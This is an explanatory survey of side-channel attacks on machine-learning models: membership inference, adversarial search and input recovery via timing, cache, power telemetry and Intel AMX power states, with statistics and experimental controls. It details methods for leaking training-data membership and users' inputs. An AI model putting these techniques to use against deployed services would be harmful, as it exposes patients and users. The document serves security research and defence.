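# Membership inference, adversarial examples and input recovery through software side channels

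## Three attacks and what a side channel adds to them

Running a machine-learning model takes a certain amount of time, loads particular parts of memory, changes the contents of the processor's caches and, if the answer travels over a network, produces packets of particular sizes. A software side channel is an unintended signal of this kind that an attacker can read through software or a network, without attaching probes to the device. Cryptographers have long worried about such signals because they can reveal secret keys. In machine learning, the secrets at risk are the training data, the model's confidence in its answer, and the inputs that other people send.

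Three attacks can use software side channels. Membership inference means deciding whether a given example was in a model's training set. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Input recovery means learning some or all of what another user sent to a model. There is already a large literature on membership inference and adversarial examples using query-only attacks, which rely only on the inputs sent to a model and the answers it returns. A side channel therefore matters for those two only if it reveals something the answers don't. In input recovery, the attacker normally can't see the answers the other user receives.

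### Three cases

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers on Texas hospital discharge data. Using only the classifiers' answers, they distinguished patients in the training set from other patients with over 70% accuracy. The attacker already holds the patient's record and learns that the hospital used it to train the model. If the model was trained on people with a particular disease, this reveals the patient's diagnosis. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) adds that small hospital cohorts raise the risk, because models often memorise them heavily. Membership inference can occasionally help the person behind the data. In *TranScope*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) propose it as supporting evidence for writers who suspect that a company trained on their work.

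The usual worry about adversarial examples is that they could endanger people in or near a car. A pattern on or near a road sign can make a recognition system miss the sign or report one that is not there. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of published attacks against commercial systems. Some worked every time against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than earlier work on academic models had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly memorise where a sign is.

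Input recovery harms the user. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded encrypted traffic from 28 commercial language models and trained classifiers to spot one topic, the legality of money laundering, among unrelated questions. Encryption hid the words but not the sizes and timing of the packets. They project that if one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic, an eavesdropper on 17 of the models could identify 5–20% of those conversations without a false alarm. The harm is greatest where the eavesdropper is a government and the topic alone can get the user into trouble.

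### Why one quantity serves two attacks

Surveys usually put these attacks in separate categories. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), for instance, lists adversarial examples under attacks on a model's integrity and membership inference under attacks on privacy, although both depend on the same number.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss on the training examples. For a classifier, the usual loss on an example x with correct label y is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.6 gives about 0.51. Training reduces the loss on other examples only indirectly, so members tend to end up with lower loss and higher confidence than non-members from the same population. The simplest membership attack calls x a member if its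 loss is below a threshold.

The gap is widest when a model overfits, meaning it does much better on its training set than on new data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) shows that overfitting is sufficient for membership leaks. But it is not the only cause. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) reports vulnerable records, including those of cancer patients, in models that generalise well.

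Raw loss is a crude guide because some examples are easy. A clear photograph of a ship gets a low loss whether or not it was in the training set. Attackers correct for this with shadow models, which they train on known data to learn how members and non-members differ. Shokri and colleagues introduced the technique, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, turned it into a separate test for each example. They train some shadow models with x and some without it, fit a normal distribution to the losses on x in each group, and compare the two likelihoods:

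Λ(x) = p(observed loss | x in the training set) / p(observed loss | x not in the training set)

A ratio well above 1 suggests that x was in the training data, because it indicates that the model is more confident about x than it would have been without training on x.

Someone searching for an adversarial example wants to lower the same confidence. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) write the search as minimising the probability of the correct label, p(y | x + δ), over changes δ below a fixed size. Their method takes a small step in a random direction, keeps it if that probability fell, and otherwise tries the opposite step. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the median image needed 944 queries before the model misclassified it. Many other attacks try to close the gap between the two largest class probabilities, as *Mitigating Black-Box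 Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes.

A signal that rises and falls with confidence can therefore help with both membership inference and the search for adversarial examples. In an early-exit network, for example, computation stops once an intermediate layer is confident enough, so a short running time means high confidence. An attacker could take one fast run as weak evidence of membership, or could time many slightly altered inputs and look for alterations that slow the network down. To find adversarial examples, the attacker only needs to know whether the signal rose or fell between two nearby inputs, but to infer membership, the attacker has to compare the signal's level with what a non-member would have produced, which may require building and timing shadow models. Input recovery works wherever execution varies with the content of the input, whether or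 not it also varies with confidence.

### How much of the answer the attacker sees

| Access | What the attacker sees | Route to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every parameter of the model | Compute the confidence and its gradient directly |
| Scores | A probability or confidence value for the classes | Read it from the answer |
| Labels only | The final decision | Estimate it from how much change the input tolerates before the decision flips |
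| Time only | The length of a run, or another side-channel signal | Infer it, if execution depends on it |

An attacker who has the weights can follow the gradient of the loss, and Guo and colleagues write that seemingly all classifiers of natural images are vulnerable to this. An attacker who sees only scores needs more queries, but the attack is still practical. Guo and colleagues tested their method on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned confidence values. An attacker who sees only labels needs even more queries. Kalyanapu and colleagues write that the first label-only membership attack on image classifiers was about as accurate as the confidence-based ones but needed thousands of queries.

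Model owners who know this tend to perturb or withhold their scores, which helps mainly against attackers who rely on them. The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) perturbs the scores but preserves the label, so it has no effect on label-only attacks. An attacker who measures the model's execution does not need the model's output.

An execution signal can reveal more about membership than a predicted label does, so time-only access may not be the weakest kind. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) compares three attacks on the same small image classifiers: one with full scores, one with labels, and one with only the chip's power consumption and no model output. The power attack used physical probes, so it is not a software side channel, but the comparison is still useful. On one network, the AUC, which is the chance that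 an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, was 0.94 with scores, 0.90 with labels and 0.91 with power alone. Power beat labels in 11 of 16 configurations. However, these networks overfit badly. The same network classified 94% of its training images correctly but only 19% of new ones, and a gap that large makes any membership attack easier.

### Where the attacker stands

An attacker's position determines which signals they can measure. A remote client is an ordinary customer who sends queries and times the replies, and those times include network delays. A network observer, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi, sends nothing and watches other people's encrypted traffic. McDonald and Bar Or explain that this traffic leaks information because the usual encryption produces a ciphertext as long as the plaintext plus a constant, so packet sizes vary with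 the size of the text inside.

A co-resident attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine as the victim model. Cloud computing makes this plausible because providers save money by putting several customers' virtual machines on one processor. In *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical*, Liu, Yarom and colleagues assume a co-resident attacker who has no special privileges, shares no memory with the victim and runs on a different core.

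A privileged host controls the operating system or the hypervisor, the software layer that runs virtual machines, so it can normally read the model's memory. Secure enclaves are designed to prevent this. In *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*, Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021) describe how the hardware in Intel's version, SGX, shields an enclave's memory from the operating system, the hypervisor and even the firmware. They explain that people want this protection because the data, the model and the machine may belong to three parties who do not trust one another. But the host still schedules the enclave and manages its memory pages, and researchers have repeatedly used side channels to recover information the enclave should have kept confidential.

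Kalyanapu and colleagues give the attacker more access than any of these positions does. Their attacker downloads a model, runs it on their own machine, and reads the hardware counters, which tally processor events such as cache misses. A copyright auditor could do the same. This setup gives clean measurements of membership, but the machine has no other user whose input could be recovered.

The attacks also differ in who supplies the input. In membership inference and adversarial search, the attacker usually supplies it and can run it again to average out noise. In input recovery, someone else supplies it, and the attacker may get only one chance to observe the run.

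### How execution comes to depend on data

The simplest cause of a leak is a branch, where the data determines which code the program runs. In *FLUSH+RELOAD*, Yarom and Falkner exploited a branch in the encryption program GnuPG, which performed a squaring for every bit of a secret number and an extra multiplication only when the bit was 1. Anyone who could see when the multiplication code ran could recover the bits. An early exit in a neural network is also a branch, and it depends on the network's confidence.

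Programmers also introduce leaks when they write code that skips unnecessary work. Many values inside a neural network are zero, and optimised code may skip multiplying by them. The running time then depends on how many zeros an input produces. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) cites an attack that predicts a model's classification from this timing. Prefix caches leak information in a similar way. They store intermediate results so that a language model can skip recomputing the start of a prompt it has already processed. An unexpectedly quick reply therefore suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

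A table lookup can take the same number of steps for every input and still leak information through the address it reads. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a row number and fetches that row from a large table, so the memory locations it touches depend on the text. Kalyanapu and colleagues attribute their membership signal to this step, and say that text like the training data leads to rows that lie closer together. They call the models they tested constant-time because total running time differed by less than 1.2% between members and non-members. The models do not meet the stricter definition of constant-time, which requires that neither running time nor memory accesses depend on secret data.

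Differences in memory access become visible through the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data in units called lines, usually of 64 bytes. An access is a hit if the data is already in the cache, and takes little time. Otherwise it is a miss, and the processor has to fetch the data from further away. On Yarom and Falkner's test machine, a load from the nearest cache measured 44 processor cycles, while over 98% of loads from main memory took 270 to 290. Processor cores have small caches of their own but typically share the largest one, the last-level cache, so a program on one core can detect traces of a program on another.

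In Flush+Reload, the attacker evicts a line of memory it shares with the victim, such as part of a common library, from the cache, then waits and times how long the line takes to load. A fast load means the victim used the line in the meantime.

In Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, waits, and times how long it takes to load that data again. A slow load means the victim's activity pushed some of the data out of the cache.

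Flush+Reload is more precise than Prime+Probe because it identifies a single cache line, but it requires shared memory. Liu and colleagues note that virtualisation vendors advise against sharing memory between virtual machines, and they know of no cloud provider that ignores this advice. Prime+Probe doesn't need shared memory, and Liu and colleagues made it work between virtual machines on different cores. However, it identifies only a cache set, a group of slots for which many addresses compete, so an attacker can more easily mistake unrelated activity for the victim's. Laboratory figures for either technique deserve some caution. Yarom and Falkner recovered an average of 96.7% of the key bits across virtual machines from a single signature or decryption, but the computers were otherwise idle.

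### The boundary with physical probes

Power consumption and electromagnetic emissions also depend on data, because a circuit draws current when its bits switch. Measuring them has traditionally required physical access to the device. In one attack that Mohammadi and colleagues review, researchers placed a probe next to a graphics processor and recorded about 15 million traces over ten days to extract a network's weights. Neither that attack nor the one by Sanjaya and Mishra, who wired measuring equipment to microcontrollers, used a software side channel.

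The distinction between physical and software side channels is less clear now that many processors measure their own power and report it to software. Intel's RAPL interface is the standard example. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) recounts how the PLATYPUS attack used RAPL's low-resolution readings in place of a probe, and *HOMARD* (2026) describes how such telemetry has made some power analysis possible with software alone. Power use can also affect timing. A processor that reaches its power limit lowers its clock frequency, so data that needs more energy to process also takes longer. *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* (2022) explains this mechanism, which another group also discovered and named Hertzbleed. Attacks through RAPL or a throttled clock count as software side channels because the definition depends on how the attacker takes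 the reading, even though the leak begins as a physical one.

### Measuring success

Researchers often test a membership attack on equal numbers of members and non-members and report its accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. This figure can be badly misleading when members are rare. If attack A flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members, while attack B flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members, A scores 60% and B about 52%. But among 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training set, A would flag 600 members and 39,600 non-members, while B would flag 50 members and 99 non-members. About 1.5% of the people A flags would be members, compared with about a third of those B flags.

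| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a balanced test | 60% | about 52% |
| Members flagged | 600 | 50 |
| Non-members flagged | 39,600 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.5% | 34% |

Attack A scores higher on the balanced test, but a flag from it is almost no evidence that someone is a member. About a third of the people Attack B flags are members. It misses most members, but the breach is serious for the 50 it correctly identifies.

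Real attacks behave like A. Carlini and colleagues applied the simple loss threshold to an image classifier with 92% test accuracy, and the attack was 60% accurate on a balanced test. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right 48% of the time. It was good at recognising non-members by their high loss. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members found when almost no non-members are wrongly labelled as members.

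AUC is convenient because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. But it averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, including rates above 50% that no attacker would find useful. One of Sanjaya and Mishra's configurations has an AUC of 0.77, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it finds 0.5% of the members, half of what random guessing would find.

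None of these measures makes a test valid if the non-members differ from the members in some way other than membership. Carlini and colleagues define membership inference as a game in which members and non-members come from the same distribution. Kalyanapu and colleagues instead treat detecting unfamiliar kinds of text as equivalent to membership inference for language models. One of their tests compares *New York Times* articles from before 2019 with later ones, so their headline accuracy of 98% may reflect changes in subject and vocabulary. It does not establish that anyone could tell whether a particular older article was in the training set.

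Adversarial examples need different measures, and Guo and colleagues use three: how often the search succeeds, how many queries it takes and how much it changes the input. A side channel could reduce the number of queries without affecting the other two, for instance by giving a label-only attacker something closer to a score. For input recovery, the rarity of the target matters as much as it does in the table above, so McDonald and Bar Or project their results to one target conversation among 10,000 others instead of relying on the far more balanced mix in their own data.

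## How a noisy measurement becomes evidence

The measured time for a model to process the same input varies slightly from run to run because other programs compete for the processor, the caches hold different data, and network delays change. To learn from these timings, an attacker normally follows five steps: calibrate, measure, average, compare with a profile, and decide.

The attacker first calibrates by measuring how long the system takes when the secret plays no part. In *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023) wanted to time only the last step of an object detector, which removes duplicate boxes, so they timed all-black images, which leave that step almost nothing to do, and subtracted the result from later timings. The attacker then times the input of interest, repeatedly if possible, and compares the average with a profile, a record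 of times for inputs whose secret the attacker already knows. The attacker uses a threshold or a small classifier to infer the secret from this comparison.

An attacker can build the timing profile by querying the target itself. In *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, Akinsanya and Brennan describe an attacker who is an ordinary client of a skin-cancer service. The attacker submits pictures of moles with known diagnoses, records how long each reply takes, and trains a small network to predict the diagnosis from the time. Akinsanya and Brennan averaged five runs per picture on a local network and ten over the internet. A real victim may send a picture only once, which would leave the attacker with a single timing to classify and no way to average out its noise.

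Membership is harder to profile because the attacker usually doesn't know which examples the target trained on. The attacker can get around this by training shadow models on known data and timing them on members and non-members. These times predict the target's well only if the shadow models run on similar hardware and software, which a remote attacker may be unable to arrange. Attackers who see scores don't have this problem, since a probability of 0.9 means the same on any machine.

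### How many measurements an attacker needs

Suppose a secret has two possible values, and the mean times for the two are D apart. Individual timings scatter around each mean with standard deviation s. The attacker averages n timings and chooses the value whose mean is nearer, which puts the threshold at the midpoint. If the timings are independent, their average has standard deviation s/√n. The threshold is D/2 from either mean, so

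P(error) = Φ(−D√n / 2s)

where Φ is the normal distribution function: Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) gives realistic figures: a delay of up to 20,000 cycles when an Intel matrix unit wakes from its deepest power-saving state, and noise of about 30,000 cycles over one network hop. With these values, the attacker is wrong about 37% of the time after one measurement and about 1% of the time after 49. The number of measurements needed grows with the square of s/D, so for an older Intel unit with a delay of about 150 cycles and the same noise, reaching 1% error would take about 866,000. If each run of the model takes 50 milliseconds, 49 measurements take about 2.5 seconds and 866,000 take 12 hours.

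These numbers assume independent, normally distributed noise, and real attacks need more measurements. Network delays are skewed because congestion can make a reply very late, but nothing makes it much earlier than usual. Crosby, Wallach and Riedi (2009) observed in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* that low percentiles distinguish network timings better than means do. *Time and Time Again* (Vanderlinden, Van Goethem and Vanhoef, 2026) builds on this by relying partly on the fastest replies.

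Timings also depend on one another, because each run changes the caches and the processor's clock speed for the next. If neighbouring timings have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, the number of measurements needed rises from 49 to about 147. A test that ignores this dependence can also report leaks that don't exist. In *SILENT*, Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues (2025) re-examined a supposed leak in the encryption library mbedTLS for which researchers had found no cause in the code. The timings were strongly correlated, and a test that allowed for this no longer detected a leak. The team estimates that reliably detecting a leak of the reported size would have taken about 13.4 million measurements.

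Even a good statistical method can underestimate how many measurements are needed to detect a leak. Dunsche and colleagues calculated from 300 trial timings that 785 measurements would detect a known 20-cycle leak 90% of the time, but in practice 785 measurements detected it only 69% of the time.

### What repetition cannot remove

Averaging repeated measurements helps an attacker find out how the model processed an input, but it won't show whether the input was in the training data if the model processes many training inputs and many other inputs the same way.

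Suppose that 70% of members and 50% of non-members leave a network at an early exit, and the attacker calls every early exit a member. With the 20,000-cycle difference and 30,000-cycle noise from above, repetition has this effect on a balanced test:

| Timings averaged per image | Exits misread | Membership accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 52.6% |
| 9 | 16% | 56.8% |
| 49 | 1% | 59.8% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 60.0% |

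After 49 timings, the attacker knows which exit each image took, so more timings add almost nothing. Half of the non-members also took the early exit, so the false-positive rate stays at about 50%. *GATEBLEED* reports a similar gap on an early-exit Transformer, where the attack identified the exit every time but got membership right only 81% of the time.

To do better, the attacker needs different information, such as how often shadow models exit early on the same image when it was not in their training data. Alternatively, the attacker can try dataset inference, the easier problem of deciding whether a whole set of examples was used in training. Here the overlap does average out. Among 200 images, the attacker would expect about 140 early exits if the model had trained on them and about 100 if it hadn't, with chance variation of about 7 either way. But a small bias in choosing the images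 also accumulates, so dataset inference needs especially careful controls.

### Amplification and coarse timers

An attacker can sometimes make a small difference larger instead of measuring it more often. This is called amplification, and it works by making the victim repeat the leaking step within one measurement. A 150-cycle difference repeated 100 times becomes 15,000 cycles, while the network adds its noise only once. The formula then gives 87 measurements instead of 866,000 for 1% error, and the victim performs the step about 8,700 times in total.

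Repeating a step within one measurement works best when most of the noise comes from outside that step. If the step itself is the main source of noise, repeating it is no better than taking more measurements. The attacker must also control the input. Biton and colleagues, for example, tile copies of one object into a single image, but an attacker cannot do that to a picture another user has already sent.

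Amplification also helps against coarse timers. Browsers limit the precision of their clocks partly to stop programs from timing individual cache accesses. *ShowTime*, a framework that Bognar, Piessens and Verbauwhede helped to develop, converts one kind of processor leak into another and then amplifies the timing difference until a coarse timer can detect it.

A coarse clock can reveal a small difference even without amplification. If a clock ticks once a millisecond and measurements start at random moments, an extra 250 microseconds adds a tick to the reading a quarter of the time. The chance of seeing this at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which passes 95% at n = 11. Vanderlinden and colleagues needed 13 requests in their experiment.

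### How small a difference survives the network

Variation in network delay, called jitter, is usually the largest source of noise for a remote attacker. Vanderlinden and colleagues measured its effect with a Google Cloud server that took one millisecond per request plus an adjustable delay. They timed round trips from their university, on the same continent, and detected an extra 50 microseconds 95% of the time with 2,944 requests. Detecting an extra 25 microseconds at the same success rate took 10,337 requests, or 3.5 times as many, close to the factor of four that the formula predicts. They detected no delay shorter than 25 microseconds within 100,000 requests. In *Listen to the whispers*, Kettle reports reliably detecting differences of less than a millisecond on live websites within ten seconds.

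Vanderlinden and colleagues avoided network jitter by using timestamps that the server's operating system adds to its packets. The server stamps one packet when a request arrives and another when the reply leaves, so the difference between them excludes travel time across the network. With microsecond timestamps, they could detect differences of 750 nanoseconds. However, only about 50 of the 730,557 domains they scanned appeared to use timestamps finer than a millisecond, and most of those were false positives. The three large content delivery networks they tested, which relay traffic for many websites, didn't pass on the original server's timestamps.

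Attackers can detect much smaller timing differences from inside the same data centre. *Out of the Box Testing* (Kario, 2023) simulated this setting with two machines connected through one switch. About 1.6 million measurements were enough to detect a difference of one processor cycle, which is less than a nanosecond. Across six router hops and about five kilometres, Kario detected a ten-cycle difference with 284 million measurements.

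| Path | Difference detected | Measurements | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 cycle, under 1 ns | 1.6 million | Kario |
| Six router hops, about 5 km | 10 cycles, about 3 ns | 284 million | Kario |
| Internet, server's microsecond timestamps | 750 ns | about 80,000 | Vanderlinden and colleagues |
| Internet, round trips | 25 µs | 10,337 | Vanderlinden and colleagues |

Kario concludes that the number of measurements an attacker can collect limits detection more than distance does. This is probably too optimistic for attacks on neural networks, because Kario's server did little more than count down from a small number. Small differences became harder to detect once a job took about a millisecond or more, and many models take longer. At 50 milliseconds a run, 284 million measurements would take more than five months.

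The real limit for round trips over the internet may be lower than 25 microseconds. By the square law, detecting a 10-microsecond difference should have taken about 65,000 requests, yet Vanderlinden and colleagues failed with 100,000. One possible reason is that they used the box test, which checks whether chosen percentile ranges overlap. Kario found it much less sensitive than tests that compare timings in pairs. Dunsche and colleagues used a different test and detected a login leak over a nearby internet connection with about 7,000 measurements. The leak was about 11 microseconds when measured on the server itself. However, their test allowed a 10% false-positive rate, and they don't report how often it would succeed. They estimate that detecting the leak between continents would take about 397,000 measurements.

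### What a sound experiment must control

An attack can score well in a test without having learned what its designers think it has.

**Repeated images.** A model does nearly the same work each time it processes a particular image, so the image may have a recognisable running time. If the same images appear in the profile and the test, a classifier can recognise an image by its time and recall the label, even if it would fail on new images. Experimenters should therefore divide the images, not just the timings, between profile and test. They should also try the attack on a system that shouldn't leak, as Akinsanya and Brennan did with networks that perform the same computation for every input. Their attack on one such network, AlexNet, was 47% accurate on the mole pictures, where guessing gives 50%.

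If an experimenter times all the members in the morning and all the non-members in the afternoon, a timing difference caused by a change in server load can be mistaken for a sign of membership. Kario compares this to measuring temperatures in Phoenix in January and Seattle in June, then concluding that Seattle is hotter. Timing the inputs in random order and comparing neighbouring measurements remove most of the problem.

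The measuring program can also create a difference. In Kario's first set-up, the test reported a difference between two identical requests in eight out of ten trials, although its threshold should have allowed one false alarm in 10,000. The program's behaviour varied slightly with the type of request it was about to send. The false alarms stopped when Kario generated all the requests in advance, in random order, and sent them with the same code. Kario recommends always including identical requests under different labels, since any difference between them indicates a fault in the set-up.

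**Class differences.** Akinsanya and Brennan found that several networks classified benign moles faster than malignant ones. Suppose 80% of benign and 40% of malignant images exit early, whether or not they were in the training set. If 90% of the members but only 10% of the non-members are benign, an attacker who calls every early exit a member will be 66% accurate without detecting membership. The experimenter has to either give the two groups the same mix of classes or compare them within each class.

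**Different sources of data.** Members and non-members can differ in less obvious ways. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tests for this with attacks that never use the model. These should get an AUC of 0.5, but they did better on many test sets for large pretrained models. Sometimes the non-members were newer. In other cases, people had collected the two groups slightly differently, or the groups matched on average but had different outliers. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports that severe problems of this kind remained in most of the recent text and image test sets it examined. In simulations in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), attacks looked stronger when the non-members came from a different distribution.

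The cleanest solution is to choose at random which examples the model trains on. When that is impossible, experimenters can repeat the attack on a model trained on none of the data, as *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does. If the attack is 60% accurate on the target and 57% accurate on this "blind" model, only the extra three points are evidence of membership. In a timing experiment, both models would also need to run on the same hardware.

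Outsiders testing a commercial model can't choose its training data and often can't obtain a comparable blind model. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that without a proper sample of non-members, nobody can establish how well any membership attack works in practice. A more precise timer doesn't solve this problem because it doesn't provide that sample.

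## Membership inference from execution that depends on confidence

Early-exit networks are the natural place to test whether timing reveals membership, because their running time depends on confidence by design. An early-exit network is an ordinary network, called the backbone, with small classifiers attached at several depths. An image passes through the first group of layers, and the first small classifier converts the result into a probability for each class. If the highest probability is above a threshold, the network returns that class and stops. Otherwise, processing continues through the next group of layers to the next classifier. The backbone's own classifier at the end gives an answer whatever its confidence.

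Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and each group of layers takes 5 milliseconds. A training image and a similar new image might then go through the network like this:

| | Confidence at exit 1 | Confidence at exit 2 | Confidence at exit 3 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | 0.94, stops | | | 5 ms |
| New image | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.97, stops | 15 ms |

Training reduces the loss at all the exits together, so even the first classifier tends to give training images higher probabilities than new ones. More training images therefore pass the threshold early, and their average running time is shorter. But a short running time is only weak evidence that an image was in the training set. Easy new images also exit early, as do new images that the network confidently gets wrong, because the threshold applies to whichever class has the highest probability.

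### What exit depth adds to the model's answers

*Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured how much an attacker gains by knowing which exit an input took. The study used eight backbones, each with two to six exits, and six datasets, including photographs, shopping records and hospital records. Each dataset was split at random into four equal parts. One part trained the target model, another supplied its non-members, and the other two did the same for a shadow model. Because the split was random, members and non-members came from the same distribution, a control that many later experiments on large models lack.

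They first found that query-only membership attacks did worse on early-exit networks than on the same backbones without the extra exits. On ResNet-56, a common image network, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, an attack with access to the model's scores was 71% accurate against the plain network and 54% against the early-exit versions. On VGG-16, trained on the 100-class CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 87% to 59%.

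The usual measure of overfitting, training accuracy minus test accuracy, doesn't explain this, because it hardly changed when Li and colleagues added exits. But members' losses rose and overlapped more with those of non-members. The overlap was greatest at the early exits, probably because a shallow classifier has less capacity to memorise its training set. Since many images leave at those exits, the attacker sees fewer outputs from the deep layers that memorise most.

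The attacker can use exit depth to regain some of what they lose. Non-members made up a larger share of the images at later exits, so a late exit is evidence against membership. Depth also helps the attacker interpret the model's output, since the same loss has different implications for membership at exit 1 than at exit 6. Li and colleagues therefore built a hybrid attack that uses both. With score access, the attacker feeds the exit number into the attack model along with the scores. With label-only access, the attacker still measures how much change each input tolerates before its label flips, but uses a separate threshold for each exit. On a WideResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-100, knowing the exit raised attack accuracy from 68% to 77%.

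The gains were largest with label-only access, but Li and colleagues' calculation may exaggerate them. They averaged the attack's accuracy across the exits, apparently without weighting each exit by how many images left there. If 90 of every 100 images leave at an exit where the attack is 55% accurate and the other ten leave at one where it is 80% accurate, the attack is right for 57.5% of images, but the unweighted average is 67.5%. The exaggeration could be large because members and non-members are easiest to separate at the late exits, which few images may reach.

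All of these attacks also used the model's scores or labels. The experiments show that adding exit depth improves such attacks, but they don't measure how well an attack would work with exit depth alone.

### Reading the exit from the response time

So far the attacker has known the exit number, which a real service would have no reason to report. Li and colleagues next recovered it from timing. They sent many images to the network, timed each one ten times and averaged the results. The averages formed one cluster for each exit, the fastest for the first exit. They then used a standard method for finding the gaps between clusters to assign an exit to every image.

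Clustering the target's response times gives the attacker exit numbers, which mean roughly the same thing on any machine, so the attacker doesn't need to time shadow models on similar hardware. The shadow model can even have a different architecture from the target. With a WideResNet-32 target and a VGG-16 shadow model, exit depth still raised the attack's accuracy from 72% to 79%.

With four models running at once, each on its own graphics processor, clustering identified the right exit more than 99.9% of the time. With 16 models sharing the four processors, average accuracy ranged from 71% to over 99%, depending on the network and the dataset. In the worst case, MobileNet on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across different numbers of exits was 40 percentage points, so the attack must have failed badly on some of those networks. Hybrid attacks that used these less reliable exit numbers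 still generally did better than attacks without them.

Li and colleagues did not attack a model over a real network. They added simulated, normally distributed noise to local timings. They also calculated how many queries an attacker would need to tell two neighbouring exits apart:

N = 2(1.96σ / D)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and D is the difference in running time, which they take to be between 3 and 11 milliseconds. With noise of 10 milliseconds, the formula gives 86 queries for a 3-millisecond difference and 7 for an 11-millisecond one. They describe N as enough to distinguish the exits with more than 95% confidence, but this is too generous. At N queries the expected test statistic only just reaches the 95% threshold, so the test would detect the difference about half the time. An attacker who already knows the two typical times and only has to choose between them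 would be wrong about 8% of the time.

The conclusion that remote attacks are feasible probably holds despite these objections. A difference of 3 milliseconds is 120 times the 25 microseconds that Vanderlinden and colleagues detected across the internet. With neural networks this slow, an attacker can easily tell which exit an input took, but the overlap between members and non-members limits the attack.

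The obvious defence is to hold every answer until the slowest path would have finished, but this gives up the speed that early exits provide. Li and colleagues instead propose TimeGuard, which adds a random delay whose length depends on a secret key and a hash of the input. The same input always gets the same delay, so an attacker can't average it away by repeating a query. For images, TimeGuard uses a hash designed to stay the same under small changes. For other records it uses an ordinary cryptographic hash, so changing one digit produces a new delay. An attacker could perhaps submit many slight variants of a record and average their response times, provided they all left at the same exit. At best, TimeGuard reduces the hybrid attack to the ordinary attack on scores or labels.

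### Timing the matrix unit instead of the model

Delaying the answer works only against an attacker who times it. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu and colleagues instead infer which path a model took from the state of a piece of shared hardware after the model has used it.

The hardware is AMX, a matrix-multiplication unit that Intel builds into each core of its recent Xeon server processors. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so AMX makes them much faster. To save power, the processor shuts the unit down in stages when it is idle, and the next multiplication has to wait for it to power back up. The team ran a single AMX instruction after idle periods of different lengths and found five distinct latencies: about 50, 600, 6,000, 9,000 and 20,000 cycles. The longest is about 10 microseconds on their machine.

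Intel had not documented these stages, so the team had to work out their cause. The stages remained when the team fixed the clock frequency, turned off Intel's automatic overclocking, changed the numbers in the matrices, varied the processor's power limit and switched operating systems. The processor's total power consumption also fell in steps, from 142.1 watts with the unit fully awake to 138.5 watts in the deepest stage. These results fit staged power-down and rule out the clock-frequency effect behind Hertzbleed.

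The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same core as the model and can submit inputs to it. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker leaves AMX idle long enough for it to power down.
2. The model processes the input, using AMX for some or all of its layers.
3. When the operating system switches back to the attacker's program, it executes one AMX instruction and times it. A fast instruction means the model used the unit recently. A slow one means it did not.

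The attacker needs no special privileges and doesn't see the model's answer or time the model. However, the attacker's program must run on the same core as the model, while the cache attack by Liu and colleagues only required the same processor. A cloud provider that never runs two customers' programs on the same core would block this version of the attack.

**Equal running time doesn't hide the path.** Suppose a programmer pads the early exit with ordinary instructions so that both paths take 100 microseconds. The last matrix multiplication might end after 95 microseconds on the full path and after 30 on the padded one. When the attacker's program runs next, AMX has been idle for 5 microseconds in the first case and 70 in the second. The attacker can tell these apart because the unit has had longer to power down after the early exit. To hide the difference, the padding would have to use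 AMX at the right moments.

Kalyanapu and colleagues tested this on a small image network in which the early and full paths took essentially the same time. The execution time of the attacker's own instruction still differed by more than 4,000 cycles depending on whether the network had just processed a member or a non-member.

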